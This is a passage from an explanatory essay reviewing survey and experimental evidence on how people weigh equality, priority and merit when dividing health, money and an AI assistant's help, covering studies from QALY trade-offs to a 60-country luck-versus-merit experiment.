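| 20 mg | 400 each | 1,200 and 240 | 5 mg | 82% | 3% |
| 9.1 mg | 200 each | 1,200 and 109 | 11 mg | 38% | 12% |

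A follower of maximin would equalize however much this lowered the total, so the drop to 38% suggests that few applicants held that view. An egalitarian with a k of 0.75 would equalize in the first two versions and maximize the total in the third.

The respondents were applicants sitting an examination, so they may have chosen 800 milligrams each because it looked like a neat solution. But Yaari and Bar-Hillel got almost identical answers to the original question from economists and graduate students in Israel and the United States. A more serious worry is that milligrams are not an exact measure of well-being. Anyone who suspected that the thousandth milligram does less good than the hundredth had a utilitarian reason to equalize.

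Support for equal benefit fell sharply when the same numbers described tastes. In this version, Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. Of the respondents, 28% equalized the benefit and 35% chose the largest total. When Smith would pay only 20 cents, 6% equalized the benefit and 47% chose the largest total. Respondents were thus more willing to compensate Smith for a poor metabolism than for a weak liking for fruit.

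Schokkaert and Tarroux interpret such results as a rejection of welfarism, the assumption that only people's well-being matters when we compare outcomes. That would count against all three views. But respondents may instead have doubted that willingness to pay measures well-being, in which case they could hold any of the three.

Another version is harder to explain away because it still concerns needs. Smith now needs only vitamin G, which comes from avocados. Jones needs vitamin F, from grapefruit, and half a milligram of G to absorb each milligram of F. The options again include 800 each, or 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith, yet only 37% chose the equal benefit and 38% the largest total. A likely reason is that the largest total now gives each of them six avocados, the only fruit both can use, so it looks like an even split. People seem to judge how the goods are shared as well as how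 much benefit they produce.

### Whether people discount well-being as they discount money

Even a question about well-being may not reveal a belief in priority. In two studies reported in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility* (Greene and Baron, 2001), participants judged distributions of money or life expectancy and rated each outcome's utility to the person receiving it. They cared less about changes at the high end of each scale. Participants then judged distributions described in utility ratings instead of dollars or years. They discounted the high end just as much, although the ratings already allowed for the declining usefulness of money and years.

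A prioritarian would do this, but Greene and Baron think the participants made a mistake. In their view, people know that more of a good thing usually helps less, and they wrongly apply this rule to utility. In one experiment, participants were also risk-averse about utility in gambles, which may not involve giving one person priority over another. If Greene and Baron are right, people may reject the largest total because they misread the scale rather than because they hold the priority view.

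The evidence does not settle whether discounting the high end of well-being is a mistake. A person can reasonably be cautious about their own well-being, and the gambles may show only this caution. In Layard and Oparina's survey, confused respondents discounted the high end less than the others did, whereas a simple misunderstanding would have led them to discount it more.

Layard and Oparina fixed the importance of raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 3 at 100. The median respondent valued a rise from 9 to 10 at 49, close to the 51 that square-root priority implies. But respondents were told to rely on their own understanding of what each level represents, so someone who thought the step from 9 to 10 was a smaller improvement in a person's life would also have given it a low value. Layard and Oparina assume that the steps are equal, and cite evidence that when people answer twice,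 their answers differ by similar amounts at every point of the scale.

In a 2017 survey of Americans, described by Schokkaert and Tarroux, Weinzierl listed people's incomes and well-being side by side so that respondents would not have to guess how one affected the other. One person has lower well-being in one of the situations, and Weinzierl attributes the loss to envy. About half of the respondents did not accept this as a legitimate reason to compensate that person. All three views count a loss of well-being whatever its cause, so these respondents were not applying any of them to the figures they were given. One explanation of the Alfaland results is that people oppose some transfers because the poorest would suffer from falling further behind. The survey answers conflict with that explanation, since many people may think such suffering should not count.

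### Maximizing healthy years

Economists who evaluate medical treatments usually measure the benefit in quality-adjusted life years. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poorer health as a fraction, and the standard method is to choose whatever produces the largest sum. Schokkaert and Tarroux report a near consensus among survey respondents that maximizing the sum is unacceptable and that the worse off should get extra weight.

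The person trade-off is one way to measure how much weight people give to the severely ill. Suppose one treatment would raise 10 patients from 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health), and another would raise some patients from 0.7 to 0.9. The respondent says how many patients would have to receive the second treatment for the two to be equally good. If all the patients will live equally long, someone who maximizes healthy years says 10. A respondent who says 30 gives a health gain three times as much weight when it goes to the severely ill patients.

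As with choices about money, the respondent may give priority to the severely ill, or may think the rise from 0.2 to 0.4 does a patient more good than the scale implies. Bognar (2012) notes in *Empirical and Armchair Ethics* that the burden-of-disease measure of the World Bank and the World Health Organization uses person trade-offs simply to find out how bad each condition is for the person who has it. Bognar also cites a study by Colin Green (2009), in which respondents gave even more priority to the worse-off group when the researchers called it "disadvantaged" than when they described its health. This suggests that concern for the worse off extends beyond severe illness.

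Other researchers estimate the inequality-aversion parameter by asking people to compare distributions of health. Schokkaert and Tarroux put the estimates for health alone between 1 and 10. When the less healthy group is also the poorer one, the estimates are usually much higher. Dolan and Tsuchiya (2011) reported a value of 29. *Eliciting the level of health inequality aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2017) found a median of 10.95 among 244 members of the public.

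Robson and colleagues suspected that a simple questionnaire encourages egalitarian answers. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that the team gave some respondents feedback on what their choices implied and showed others a video in which characters argued about total health and its distribution. Respondents became less averse to inequality, but the inequality-aversion parameter was still around 10.

Schokkaert and Tarroux attribute the high figures to cumulative deprivation, because the people with worse health in these questions also have less money. A respondent may be using health care to make up for poverty, in which case the estimate mixes concern about health with concern about income. In studies by Abásolo and Tsuchiya, no parameter fit the responses, because respondents' ratings did not always rise when somebody's health improved.

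The parameters are higher in health studies than in income studies partly because health differs far less between groups than income does. With an e of 0.5, an extra euro counts about twice as much for someone with €800 a month as for someone with €3,300. If a poor group expects 62 healthy years and a rich group 74, an extra year for the poor group counts twice as much only when the parameter reaches 3.9. It counts seven times as much with a parameter of 10.95, and about 170 times as much with one of 29. The health estimates therefore show a much stronger concern for the worse off than the income estimates do, but the parameters alone exaggerate the difference.

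Recent work also casts doubt on poverty as the main explanation. Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, asked 115 British adults to divide resources between two groups without mentioning the groups' incomes, and still estimated a median parameter of 31.1. In one round, two groups of equal size started at 10 on a health scale from 0 to 100. Participants had 90 units to divide, and each unit raised one group's health by one point or the other's by a quarter of a point.

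| Parameter | Health of the two groups | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (largest total) | (100, 10) | 110 |
| 1 | (70, 17.5) | 87.5 |
| 31.1 | (29, 27.7) | 56.7 |
| infinity (maximin) | (28, 28) | 56 |

The median participant would thus give up almost half of the possible total for near-equality. But near equality, small differences in the answer produce large differences in the estimated parameter. It is about 10 for a participant who leaves the healthier group 15% ahead in such a round, and about 28 for one who leaves it 5% ahead.

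Allanson and Robson classify 75% of participants as prioritarian, 24% as following maximin and 1% as seeking efficiency. Because there are only two groups and no bystander, an egalitarian could easily be classified as prioritarian. Results elsewhere are more divided. In a Canadian survey of nearly 2,000 people by Hurley and colleagues, nearly half had a parameter below 1 and nearly half had one above 3.

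### Older and younger patients

Inequality in health also includes inequality in how long people live. Under the fair-innings principle, a younger patient should receive a life-saving treatment before an older one if both would gain the same number of years, because the older patient has already lived longer. In Bognar's example, a drug can give ten more healthy years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. Maximizing healthy years gives no reason to prefer either patient. Square-root priority, applied to length of life, gives the 20-year-old's ten years about 1.7 times the weight of the 70-year-old's. It would still favor the younger patient if the drug gave that patient only six years and the older one ten. The equality view also favors the younger patient, since treating the older one would widen the gap between their lifespans.

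In *Fair Innings*, Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of about 2,000 French adults to choose between treating a younger patient and an older one. When both patients would gain equally, about half of the respondents chose to treat the younger one, a third were indifferent and a fifth chose the older one.

Most of the indifferent third are probably not utilitarians, even though their answer matches the utilitarian one. Adler and colleagues also varied how many years the younger patient would gain. When the younger patient gained far fewer years than the older one, only about a fifth of respondents chose to treat the younger patient. The share who were indifferent hardly changed, though a utilitarian would have chosen whoever gained more. Adler and colleagues suggest that these respondents refuse on principle to discriminate between people whose lives are at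 stake, and no formula for adding up well-being captures that principle.

### One person at risk or two people with different conditions

In 2009 the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve used health surveys to argue against the priority view. They imagined a young adult who will soon develop either a very severe or a slight impairment, with equal chances. She can take only one drug, and must take it before she learns which impairment she will have. One drug would reduce a very severe impairment to a severe one, and the other would cure a slight impairment. The health scale they borrowed has eight levels, scored here from 7 for full health to 0 for death, and treats each step as an equal change in well-being.

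| | Drug for the very severe impairment | Drug for the slight impairment |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being with each impairment | 3 or 6 | 2 or 7 |
| Average | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Sum of square roots | 4.18 | 4.06 |
| Gap | 3 | 5 |

Otsuka and Voorhoeve hold that she, or a stranger choosing on her behalf, may reasonably be indifferent. Suppose instead that two people will develop the impairments, one each, and the stranger can help only one of them. Surveys suggest that most people would help the person who is worse off, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree. But on the priority view only absolute levels matter, so the square-root calculation gives the drug for the very severe impairment the same advantage in both cases. The equality view can explain why the judgments differ, because only the second case involves a gap between people.

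A prioritarian has at least two replies. One is to accept the result and hold that a stranger should protect the young adult against the worse future. The other is to apply the function g to each person's expected well-being. The young adult's expected well-being is 4.5 with either drug, so this version is indifferent in her case but still favors the worse-off person when there are two people. The drawback is that it is also indifferent when two people face equal chances and one of them is certain to end up with the very severe impairment.

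Bognar doubts that the surveys support the argument. The argument requires people to value the two improvements equally for themselves, and he notes that this assumes a constant attitude to risk across all states of health. He also cites experiments by Erik Nord and colleagues (2010) on whether distributive concerns affect how people value their own health. If they do, the contrast between the two cases is weaker than Otsuka and Voorhoeve suppose. The young adult is also not really alone, since a very severe impairment would leave her worse off than most people around her, and an egalitarian might object to that.

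Much depends on what the scale measures. Researchers had checked it against standard gambles, in which people choose between a certain state of health and a risky alternative. If the scale fits such choices, the typical person will be roughly indifferent between the drugs almost by construction. *Antiprioritarianism* (Greaves, 2015) treats a priority view about quantities of well-being and one about utilities derived from gambles as entirely different theories. A prioritarian who holds the first view can deny that indifference between two gambles shows equal gains in well-being.

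Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) later compared the two kinds of choice directly in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*. They described five imaginary lives to 300 British adults, whose median ratings of the lives were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. In the medical questions, participants chose between having one of these lives for certain and taking a gamble between a better and a worse one. In the policy questions, they chose between giving everybody the same life and giving some people a better life and others a worse one.

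When the questions involving death are excluded, the median participant treated the drop to the worse life as 2.2 times as important as the rise to the better one when choosing for themselves, and 4 times as important when choosing for society. This participant would accept a 31% chance of the worse life for themselves, but would let only 20% of the population have it. Cooper and colleagues report that 73% of participants were more averse to inequality than to personal risk, though that figure appears to include those equally averse to both.

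A prioritarian who applies g to final outcomes should answer both kinds of question the same way, so the difference in answers supports Otsuka and Voorhoeve's claim that people distinguish the two. But concern for equality need not explain the difference. The policy was certain to leave some people worse off than under the alternative, whereas the medical gamble might harm nobody, and some participants may have been unwilling to impose a certain loss. The personal questions also always came first, which may have affected the answers. A closer test would vary the order and have participants choose for a single stranger instead of themselves.

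## How distributive choices differ between societies

Apart from the Polish student groups and the children in seven societies, most participants in the studies described so far lived in rich countries, and many were students. Two large projects studied a much wider range of people. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues ran bargaining games with foragers, herders and small farmers, whose offers differed widely from students' and from one another's. Later, four economists had more than 65,000 people in 60 countries decide how much two strangers should be paid.

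### Bargaining in fifteen small-scale societies

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich et al., 2001) reported ultimatum games from fifteen small-scale societies in Africa, Asia, South America and New Guinea. The average offer in industrial societies is typically about 44% of the money. In the small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. The table shows the Machiguenga result and five others.

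| Group | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 51% | 0 of 51 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |

The Machiguenga and the Hadza both made low offers, but only the Hadza often refused them. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, α measures how much a person dislikes being behind, and anyone who accepts 20% has an α of at most one third. This dislike therefore seems to be stronger in some societies than in others.

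Some Au and Gnau responders refused offers of more than half the money, which the formula can hardly explain. Under the formula, a responder offered a share s above one half refuses only if β exceeds s/(2s − 1). For an offer of 60%, β would have to be above 3, and Fehr and Schmidt ruled out any value of 1 or more. The anthropologists had a simpler explanation, which was that in both groups a person who accepts a large unrequested gift owes the giver something in return and loses standing until they give it.

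Participants elsewhere also seemed to apply rules from daily life. Lamalera's whaling crews divide each catch by fixed shares, and Aché hunters share meat with the whole camp. The Hadza share meat too, but often under pressure, and they try to avoid sharing. The Orma of Kenya called a public-goods game the harambee game, after their custom of contributing to village projects.

### Markets, religion and doubts about the games

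Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much people gained from working with non-relatives and by how much they traded in markets. Groups that ranked higher on either scale made larger offers. The two rankings together accounted for 68% of the variation in average offers in the 2001 analysis and 47% in a fuller one, *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2005). In *Attitudes to inequality*, a review of this research, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) note that individual characteristics did not predict offers.

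Critics had good reasons for caution. The researchers had made the rankings themselves, there were only fifteen groups to compare, and procedures differed between sites. In Lamalera, for example, participants divided tobacco because money would have looked like gambling. Henrich had checked one comparison by playing the Machiguenga version of the game with graduate students in Los Angeles. They offered 48% on average, so the procedure alone probably didn't cause the low Machiguenga offers.

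*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich and colleagues, 2010) reports economic games played in fifteen populations, including a town in Missouri and the city of Accra. The stake was a day's wage everywhere, and the researchers measured market integration as the share of calories that a household bought. Their estimates implied that dictators in a community that bought all its food and followed Christianity or Islam would give about 23 percentage points more than dictators in one that grew or gathered all its food and had a local religion. Proposers in the ultimatum game would offer about 20 points more. The link with religion did not appear in every game.

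People who have never seen an abstract money game may not understand it, so the 2010 team taught each participant individually and excluded those who failed test questions. Confusion is also a poor explanation of the Machiguenga results, because random offers would average about half, and most Machiguenga offers were between 15% and 25%. The refusals of generous offers look more like mistakes, but *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich and colleagues, 2006) found them in several other places.

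One or two villages may not represent a whole society. In *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations*, Lamba and Mace (2011) ran a public-good game in 16 villages of one Indian people, the Pahari Korwa. Contributions varied about as much between these villages as they had between the societies Henrich and colleagues had studied. Henrich and colleagues maintained in a 2012 reply that culture does account for variation in their games. The cause of the larger offers remains uncertain, because local conditions may matter as much as culture and neither team could assign people to live with or without markets.

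How people interpret the game also affects how much they give. Among the Samburu of Kenya, the anthropologist Carolyn Lesorogol found that players in a dictator game gave much less when she described the task as sharing the meat of a goat. People who trade with strangers may have learned a rule for dealing with strangers' money, and may be no more generous than others at home.

Ultimatum offers also depend on what the proposer expects the responder to accept. To learn which distribution people consider fair, economists instead studied participants who had nothing to gain, and gave them a reason why one person might deserve more than another.

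### Fair shares of money that people have earned

In the games that supported the Fehr–Schmidt model, nobody had earned the money, so every common idea of fairness implied an equal split. Cappelen and colleagues (2007), in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, distinguished between these ideas by having Norwegian students invest money before they divided it. Each student chose how much to invest and was randomly assigned a rate of return.

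Suppose Ann invests 200 and quadruples it, while Ben invests 100 and doubles it. Ann's investment produces 800 and Ben's 200. There are three ways to divide the 1,000:

- An egalitarian gives each of them 500.
- A meritocrat holds people responsible for what they invested but not for the rate of return, and so divides the money two to one, into 667 and 333.
- A libertarian lets each keep what their investment produced, 800 and 200.

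"Egalitarian" here means someone who rejects inequalities from any source, a narrower position than the equality view. A meritocrat gives Ann a/(a + b) of the total, where a is Ann's investment and b is the other person's.

The students divided the money between themselves and another person, so their choices reflected self-interest as well as their views of fairness. In the researchers' model, a person keeps their fair share plus X/β, where X is the total and β is now the weight on fairness. With a β of about 3.3, an egalitarian in Ann's position would keep 500 + 300 = 800, the same amount as a libertarian who kept only their fair share. To tell such cases apart, the researchers had each student divide money in several pairs with different investments and returns. They estimated that about 44% were egalitarians, 38% meritocrats and 18% libertarians.

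The inference is simpler with spectators because they keep none of the money. In a 2000 study of Los Angeles students, the economist James Konow found that spectators mostly divided earnings in proportion to performance. In a study published in 2020, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden used this method with representative samples in the United States and Norway. Each spectator could redistribute money between two real workers, one of whom had earned $6 and the other nothing.

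Americans left more inequality than Norwegians in every version of the experiment. In both countries, spectators accepted much more inequality when the $6 had gone to the more productive worker than when it had gone to the winner of a lottery. In another version, redistribution destroyed half of whatever the spectator took from the winner. This loss made no significant difference to the inequality spectators accepted in the United States and only a weakly significant one in Norway. The two countries had similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States had more libertarians and Norway more egalitarians.

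### Two workers and a six-dollar bonus

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to 60 countries with about 80% of the world's population, as part of the Gallup World Poll. Almås and colleagues (2019) registered the design before they analyzed the data, and it lists the planned fieldwork dates as July 2018 to March 2019. Each spectator decided for one pair of workers recruited from an online labor market, and the researchers paid the workers accordingly.

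The researchers assigned each spectator at random to one of three versions:

- In the luck version, a lottery had given one worker the $6.
- In the merit version, the more productive worker had received it.
- In the costly version, a lottery had again decided, but half of any money moved was lost.

The researchers measured the inequality a spectator left as the gap between the workers' pay divided by their combined pay. This gives 1 for leaving everything with one worker, 0.5 for the middle option and 0 for equal pay. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* lists the options and the averages from the 2025 working paper.

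| Version | Leave it | Move some | Equalize | Average inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | (6, 0) | (4.5, 1.5) | (3, 3) | 0.366 |
| Merit | (6, 0) | (4.5, 1.5) | (3, 3) | 0.678 |
| Costly | (6, 0) | (3.6, 1.2) | (2, 2) | 0.417 |

*The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study online on September 7, 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's press notice *Luck or merit?*. The main published results match those in the working paper. Merit increased inequality by 85% and costly redistribution increased it by 14% (Mercer 2026, *Merit or luck?*). An early draft put the effect of merit at 0.26 instead of 0.31.

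### Why the source matters more than the cost

Changing the source of the inequality from luck to merit had about six times the effect of making redistribution costly. Almås and colleagues found that cost had a positive effect in only about a third of the 60 countries, although economists have often treated the loss from redistribution as the main reason to accept inequality.

The ratio of six depends on the two versions the researchers chose. A loss of 95% might have changed many more decisions than a loss of 50%, and few people would worry about wasting $2. In the costly version, at least 58% of spectators gave up part of the total to reduce the gap. Anyone who left the money alone scored 1, so an average of 0.417 means that at most 42% did so.

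This is hard to explain if people want to maximize total welfare. Two workers on the same platform presumably have other income, and a few dollars do about as much good for one as for the other. Taking $4 from the winner of the lottery to give the loser $2 therefore lowers total well-being, unless the loser is much poorer. Most spectators seem to have considered only the bonuses, not the workers' other income.

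Even so, the spectators responded to the cost much less than expected from the transfer studies. If a spectator applies Atkinson's function to the bonuses alone, any e above zero favors (3, 3) when redistribution is free. When half of the transferred amount is lost, the best choice is (6, 0) for e below about 0.27, (3.6, 1.2) for e up to about 1.25, and (2, 2) above that. At Capozza and Srinivasan's estimates of 0.3 to 0.6, the cost would therefore have raised average inequality from 0 to 0.5, but the actual rise was 0.05. Many spectators may have been following a rule, such as "share equally" or "leave it alone", that depends little on the cost.

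The effect of merit is a problem for all three ethical views, because each ranks outcomes only by people's levels of well-being. The luck and merit versions offer the same possible payments to the workers, so a follower of any of these views should choose the same way in both, if the workers are otherwise equally well off. No value of γ or k can reproduce a switch from (3, 3) to (6, 0) when the outcomes have not changed.

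A third party decided the workers' pay after they had finished, so a utilitarian could not defend this bonus as an incentive to work harder. The more productive worker may have made more effort and deserve compensation for it. That could justify some extra pay, but a short online task is unlikely to be so unpleasant that only the whole $6 could make up for it.

The three views could still be correct. Their defenders can treat the meritocratic response as a rule of thumb that is useful in ordinary life but inappropriate here. They can also add desert to their theories, for example by giving a benefit more weight when the recipient has earned it. Applying the theories would then require knowing what each person did as well as how well off they are.

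Some egalitarian philosophers object only to disadvantages that people could not have avoided. They would disagree with most meritocrats about talent, however. *The talent paradox* (2026), from the Norwegian School of Economics, reports a large American survey in which people accepted inequality from talent more readily than inequality from luck, even after accounting for beliefs about whether people can control each of them. Yusof and Sartor similarly found that Americans accept inequality more when buyers happen to want one worker's skills than when a lottery decides, though the workers don't control the result in either case. Ordinary ideas of merit therefore include some advantages that these philosophers would count as luck.

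### How many people hold each view of fairness

Each spectator saw only one version, so the researchers could not classify individuals and instead estimated the share of each type by comparing groups. Suppose 40% of a country's spectators accept an unequal result in the luck version and 75% accept one in the merit version. The 25% who equalize even when one worker did better are egalitarians. The 40% who accept unequal pay even when a lottery decides it are libertarians. The remaining 35%, the difference between the two acceptance rates, are meritocrats.

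This calculation assumes that nobody would accept an inequality from luck but reject one from merit. It also treats careless answers as sincere. People who pick one of the three options at random equalize a third of the time in both versions, so the method counts a third of them as egalitarians, two thirds as libertarians and none as meritocrats. If the question confused people more in some countries, those countries would appear less meritocratic than they are.

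Another ambiguity in the libertarian share is that it may include people who do not hold a general view that people are entitled to whatever they happen to get. When redistribution is free, someone who cares only about total income has no reason to prefer any option and may leave the money where it is. Someone who cares about equal chances may do the same because the lottery gave both workers an even chance.

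Worldwide, 37% of people were meritocrats, 37% libertarians and 27% egalitarians, by the published figures in Rutar (2026), in *The world's inequality paradox*. The countries with the largest shares of two of the types were far apart:

| Most meritocratic | Share | Most libertarian | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 70% | China | 71% |
| Australia | 68% | Vietnam | 64% |
| Italy | 65% | Uganda | 63% |

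Norwegians accepted the least inequality from luck, and a large majority of them equalized the workers' pay when a lottery had set it. In China, a large majority left everything with the lottery winner. Random answers cannot explain the Chinese result, because people choosing at random would do this only a third of the time. The 37% who were libertarians also show that dislike of unearned differences is far from universal.

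Richer countries tended to have a larger share of meritocrats. Almås and colleagues report a correlation of 0.62 between that share and the logarithm of income per person. People in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, accepted less inequality from luck than people elsewhere, but more inequality from merit. The share of meritocrats also differed with individualism. According to Rutar, it was about 40 percentage points higher at the individualist end of the scale than at the collectivist end.

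Countries can have few meritocrats for opposite reasons. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020) presented draft results in which people in China and Bangladesh accepted nearly as much inequality from luck as from merit. People in China accepted a great deal of both, while people in Bangladesh accepted less inequality from merit than people in any other country studied. Sensitivity to the cost of redistribution varied much less between countries, and people in rich countries were no more concerned about it than people in poor ones.

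These correlations do not show what makes a society meritocratic. Institutions that reward performance may teach people that such rewards are fair, or people who already hold this view may build such institutions. Some evidence suggests that experience affects distributive choices within a country. Almås and colleagues describe a Norwegian study in which most fifth-graders were egalitarians but most children from seventh grade on were meritocrats. In a laboratory experiment by Cassar and Klein (2019), people who had lost a tournament later redistributed more to others who had lost one.

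### Accepting luck or declining to interfere

A Chinese spectator who leaves $6 with the winner may think that the result is fair, or that a stranger should not change it. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024) tested the second explanation with students at elite universities in China and France, using several starting divisions. Chinese students left the division unchanged more often than French students did, regardless of the starting division. The Chinese students who did change it distinguished between merit and luck.

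This suggests that the global experiment understates how many people in China hold meritocratic views. It doesn't show by how much, because leaving out everyone who declined to act also leaves out sincere libertarians, who would accept any starting division. In a separate survey, *Inequality acceptance in China* (Urban, 2025) found that people there considered hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck, which supports the idea that many of them care about merit. The two results are compatible because calling luck unfair is easier than taking money from someone who was lucky.

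Adults in Shanghai also accept much more inequality than adults in Norway when the recipients are children. NHH's *Fair or Unfair?* describes an experiment in which two children completed the same task but only one received money. In Shanghai, 19% of adults fully equalized the payments, compared with 62% in Norway, and adults in Shanghai left twice as much inequality on average.

People may also disagree about whether a lottery's outcome is luck. Bertil Tungodden, one of the four economists behind the global study, told Science Norway (*Which inequalities do people think are okay?*) that some cultures have no concept of luck and find a meaning in every event. A spectator who sees events this way may think the winner was meant to have the money. Although the researchers gave every spectator the same facts, spectators may have interpreted them differently.

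### Values and beliefs about how people became rich

The experiment told spectators why one worker had more. In real life, people must judge for themselves how others became rich, so two people with the same values may reach opposite conclusions about taxes. Folkestad (2026, *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?*) finds it puzzling that people who agree that income should reflect effort disagree strongly about how much inequality to accept.

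Suppose that one person earns 100 more than another. A meritocrat who believes that 80 of this reflects performance would reduce the gap by 20, while one who believes that only 30 does would reduce it by 70. An egalitarian would remove the whole gap and a libertarian none of it, whatever they believed about its source. Beliefs about merit should therefore affect meritocrats' politics most. *Fairness and Support for Redistribution* (Harrs and Sterba, 2025) found that, in the United States and five European countries, these beliefs strongly predicted support for tax and transfer policies among meritocrats but were less predictive among everyone else. The three types also differed widely in how much redistribution they supported, so how people divide earnings between two workers is related to their political views.

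The global study measured beliefs separately by asking participants how far they agreed with explanations of why the rich are richer than the poor. Worldwide, people gave luck a larger role than merit. The 2020 draft reports that, compared with people in poor countries, people in rich countries attributed inequality more to background factors, such as family opportunities, and expected higher taxes to do less to discourage work. People in rich countries thus had two reasons to redistribute more, as they were less willing to accept inequality from luck and more inclined to believe that luck had caused it. Individuals' beliefs were uncorrelated with their choices as spectators, which suggests that the two measures capture different things.

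The same survey also asked more than 26,000 people in 60 countries about an explanation for wealth other than luck or merit, namely that the rich are richer because they have been more selfish in life. NHH's *New paper in PNAS* reports that the most common answer in most of the countries was to agree strongly. But Stockholm University's *Strong Belief that the Rich are Rich due to Selfishness* reports that opinion is sharply divided within many countries.

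Even people with a libertarian view of lotteries can support redistribution if they believe the rich are selfish. The lottery winners in the experiment had not cheated or exploited anyone, whereas people may think that some of the rich made their fortunes dishonestly. Spectators' choices therefore do not predict a country's support for taxing the rich unless the analyst also knows where its people think wealth comes from.

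People also disagree about how large pay gaps are. In *Inequality Perceptions, Distributional Norms, and Redistributive Preferences in East and West Germany*, Andreas Kuhn (2013) used survey respondents' estimates of what people in various occupations earned, and their views on what those people ought to earn. East and West Germans differed much less in how unequal they thought pay should be than in how unequal they believed it was.

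Correcting mistaken beliefs about pay would remove some of the disagreement about redistribution, but probably not all of it. East Germans supported redistribution more than West Germans did, even when both had the same perceptions of pay and the same views about what it should be.

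## People choosing how an AI system should divide resources

Researchers at Google DeepMind have used experiments similar to the global study, in which spectators divided money between two workers, to look for a rule that an AI system could follow when dividing benefits among people. In one set of studies, participants chose between two stated principles. In another, participants tried different ways of sharing money and voted for the one they preferred, and an AI system learned from the votes.

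### Choosing a rule for an assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five online studies with 2,508 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees for money, and each member was randomly assigned to one of four fields. Some fields had many trees and others few. Participants chose whether an AI assistant, which could harvest more trees for group members, would help the players who were "most disadvantaged at the start of the round" or "collect as many trees as possible", which meant working in the dense fields. Some participants chose before they knew which field was theirs, and the others chose afterwards.

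| Study | People | Version | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Basic, larger sample | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants moved a figure around a virtual field | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were computer programs | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | The rules were called "Principle A" and "Principle B" | no significant effect |

The odds ratio measures how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged. For example, a ratio of 2.6 would raise a share of 50% to 72%.

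The shares are less certain. In *How can we build human values into AI?* (2023), Gabriel and McKee describe a chart in which almost 75% of participants behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged. They put the share at almost 25% for participants who knew their field, but also describe that group's bar as half as tall, which would make it about 37%. Either figure for this group is surprisingly low, because each rule mainly helped two of the four fields, so people who simply chose the rule that benefited them would have split about evenly.

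In the fifth study, participants still saw bar charts of the harvest under each rule but no description in words, and the veil had no detectable effect. The sample was small, but the first study found a large effect with about the same number of people. The word "disadvantaged" may therefore have prompted some participants to think about fairness.

A prioritarian could choose either rule, although Weidinger and colleagues call the first one prioritarian. Suppose the four fields yield (2, 4, 10, 14) trees, and the assistant can add two trees to each of the sparse fields or six to each of the dense ones. The first option gives (4, 6, 10, 14) and the second gives (2, 4, 16, 20). If trees measure well-being, square-root priority favors the second option, while a prioritarian with a γ of 1 favors the first. Maximin also favors the first, as does the equality view for any k above 0.25.

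### Whether people kept their choice

After the harvest, participants imagined another round in a different field and chose again. The most informative participants are those whose first choice had helped them but who would now earn more by switching. The table shows how many of these participants in the second study kept their original rule.

| Original rule | Chose behind the veil | Knew their field |
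|---|---|---|
| Help the disadvantaged | 66% | 30% |
| Largest total | 29% | 33% |

Weidinger and colleagues interpret this as support for Rawls's idea that people would stand by principles they had chosen behind a veil. But participants lost nothing by keeping the rule, because the second round was hypothetical. The two groups in the first row also differed from the start. Participants who knew their field could see that the rule they chose would help them, so many were probably following their own interest, while those behind the veil chose the same rule without knowing whether it would help them. Some of the difference between 66% and 30% would therefore appear even if the veil had changed nobody's values.

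### Fairness, caution and politics

Political orientation hardly predicted which rule people chose behind the veil. In the first study, it accounted for at most 2.5% of the variation in choices. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, and whether people mentioned fairness or equality when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2%. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that concern for fairness influenced the choices more than attitudes to risk did.

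The comparison is weaker than it appears from these percentages, because participants explained their choices afterward, and anyone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged is likely to call that fair, whatever their motive. The fourth study also casts doubt on the conclusion. Helping a computer program benefits nobody, yet the veil still made participants more likely to choose the rule that favored the sparse fields. Caution about their own payoff could explain this, as in Hörisch's gamble. Some participants may also have applied a familiar idea of fairness without asking whether anyone would gain from it.

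Another limitation is that participants could choose between only two rules. Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's student groups chose a rule that guaranteed a minimum and then maximized the average, but participants here could not choose such a rule for the assistant. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such mixed principles, as well as rules that give everyone equal benefits or equal amounts of the assistant's time.

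The game also made it obvious who was worst off, which a real assistant would have to find out. Chance alone had put people in sparse fields, and most people in rich countries object much more to inequality from luck than to inequality from merit, so participants might have chosen differently if the players with small harvests had worked less. In an interview with Nautilus, *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and Gabriel called the work a proof of concept and said that principles for AI also need democratic legitimacy.

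### A rule learned from votes

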